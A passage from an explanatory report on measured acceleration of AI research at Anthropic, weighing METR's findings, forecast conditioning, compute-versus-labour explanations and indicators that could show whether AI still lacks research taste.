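The February date needs particular caution. The forecasters got it by keeping only the simulations that showed a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulations remain, and in most of them AI already has unusually good research taste. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the forecast moved later because this ruled out many of the fastest-growing simulations. The method works well if the model is sound and reality matches one of its rarer simulations, but if the model omits something, the remaining simulations may match the acceleration for the wrong reasons.

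Discarding simulations also treats the measurement as certain. Suppose the forecasters really believed that an acceleration this large had only a 4% chance. Suppose also that METR would report one 80% of the time if it existed, and 10% of the time if it didn't. After the report, the chance that it was real would be:

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

The forecasters had good reasons to go well beyond 25%. They were never fully confident in their model, and METR had seen much more evidence than it could publish. Anthropic had also estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier, so Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised. But Greenblatt, one of the best-informed outsiders, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so the AI Futures Project was not alone.

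### Is little missing, or has it just not mattered yet?

The acceleration could mean that AI now lacks very little of what research requires. It could also mean that AI still lacks something essential but has sped up the rest of research enough to double the pace of progress. These two possibilities lead to very different forecasts, because a missing capability that has had little effect so far can become the bottleneck later.

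A large uplift limits how much of the work AI can't help with. If the parts of a researcher's job are perfect complements, an uplift of 10 is possible only if AI speeds up at least 90% of the work, measured by the time it used to take. For an uplift of 3.5, the minimum is 71%. If more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another (an elasticity of 0.5), AI can produce an uplift of 10 by speeding up as little as 68%. So on Cotra's estimate, up to about a third of the old work could still be beyond AI. We can't tell from this calculation what that work is, or whether the next model will be able to do it.

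Davidson now expects full automation considerably sooner. He is less sure that progress would keep accelerating afterwards with a fixed number of chips. Some better algorithms may work only at a larger scale of training, so researchers could not discover them without more computing power. METR's failure to find a bottleneck is some evidence against this, but Davidson still thinks it "could go either way".

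He warns sceptics that if AI did not cause most of the acceleration, the most likely explanation is that each unit of research effort now yields more progress than it used to. This would also be a reason to expect faster progress, though not a reason to think AI can replace researchers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that much of the acceleration comes from increased computing power. If AI makes researchers faster, they can use more compute for experiments, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to provide it. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this added compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. Greenblatt's formula shows roughly why. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain (counted in doublings), and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

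METR had ruled out only faster growth in training compute, not in compute for experiments. But Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had reason to do, and the public can't check how much research compute it actually added. If Tadepalli is right, Cotra's figure is also too high. With twice as much extra computing power for experiments, an uplift of 4.5 would have the same effect as one of 9. AI systems would then be further from replacing researchers than the doubled pace suggests, and a shortage of chips could stop the acceleration.

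The employees' accounts fit either possibility. Someone who can test ten ideas in the time one used to take doesn't need to be as good at picking the best idea. Faster coding has in effect made up for weaker research taste, and will continue to do so only while there is enough computing power for the extra experiments. However, Brinsa reports that staff described early signs of AI working more autonomously in some parts of model training, which better coding alone would not explain.

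Outside tests suggest that some capability is still missing. Publicly available models failed InnovationEval in October, the same month METR finished its work at Anthropic. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, but the public models were at most a few months behind them. AI could double a company's pace and still be unable to reproduce one good training method by itself.

### Indicators that could tell them apart

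Redwood Research considers serial labour acceleration one of the most relevant things for AI companies to track. It is more informative when a company measures it separately for different kinds of work. Greenblatt's spring guess was 1.75 for research engineering and 1.55 for research as a whole. The two figures should rise together if AI lacks few of the necessary capabilities, but if it lacks research taste, the engineering figure should keep rising while the overall figure levels off. Emoji polls are much too crude to detect this. A company could instead randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, although METR had trouble recruiting developers willing to work without AI for its own experiment.

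In its review of the February report, METR recommended that Anthropic also track the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on each input to research. These figures would help settle Tadepalli's objection. Suppose a company finds twice as many improvements in a year. If it also used twice as much computing power on experiments, the average experiment was no more productive than before, and AI mostly helped people run more of them. If it used the same amount, people or AI systems have become better at choosing which experiments to run. Such results would be direct evidence about taste, which benchmark scores hardly provide.

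The dates when a company's staff get access to each new model help show what causes the acceleration. METR was able to use the dates when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. If AI drives the acceleration, progress should speed up some time after staff get a much better model, whether or not the company has released it. dprkay expects a fairly long delay because staff need time to benefit from the model. With only a few new models a year, one company's data will take a long time to show a clear pattern.

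It would also help to know whether the pace of progress has doubled on work that programs can't check, a question Epoch AI had to leave open for the 2024 acceleration. Repeating the same open-ended tests every few months, with graders who don't know which model did the work, would show whether the models' judgement is catching up. If progress keeps accelerating on well-specified tasks but not on open-ended ones, a bottleneck is probably coming.

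Most of this evidence belongs to the companies, which have commercial reasons to keep it secret, but anyone can examine public records of discoveries. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used such records in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether AI had made discoveries more frequent. Companies can't redact these records, and discoveries are harder to inflate than benchmark scores because they count only if they are new. New algorithms are the most relevant because they are closest to what AI researchers produce. But the records don't show who chose the problem, so judging whether AI could work alone would also require knowing how much people contributed to each discovery.
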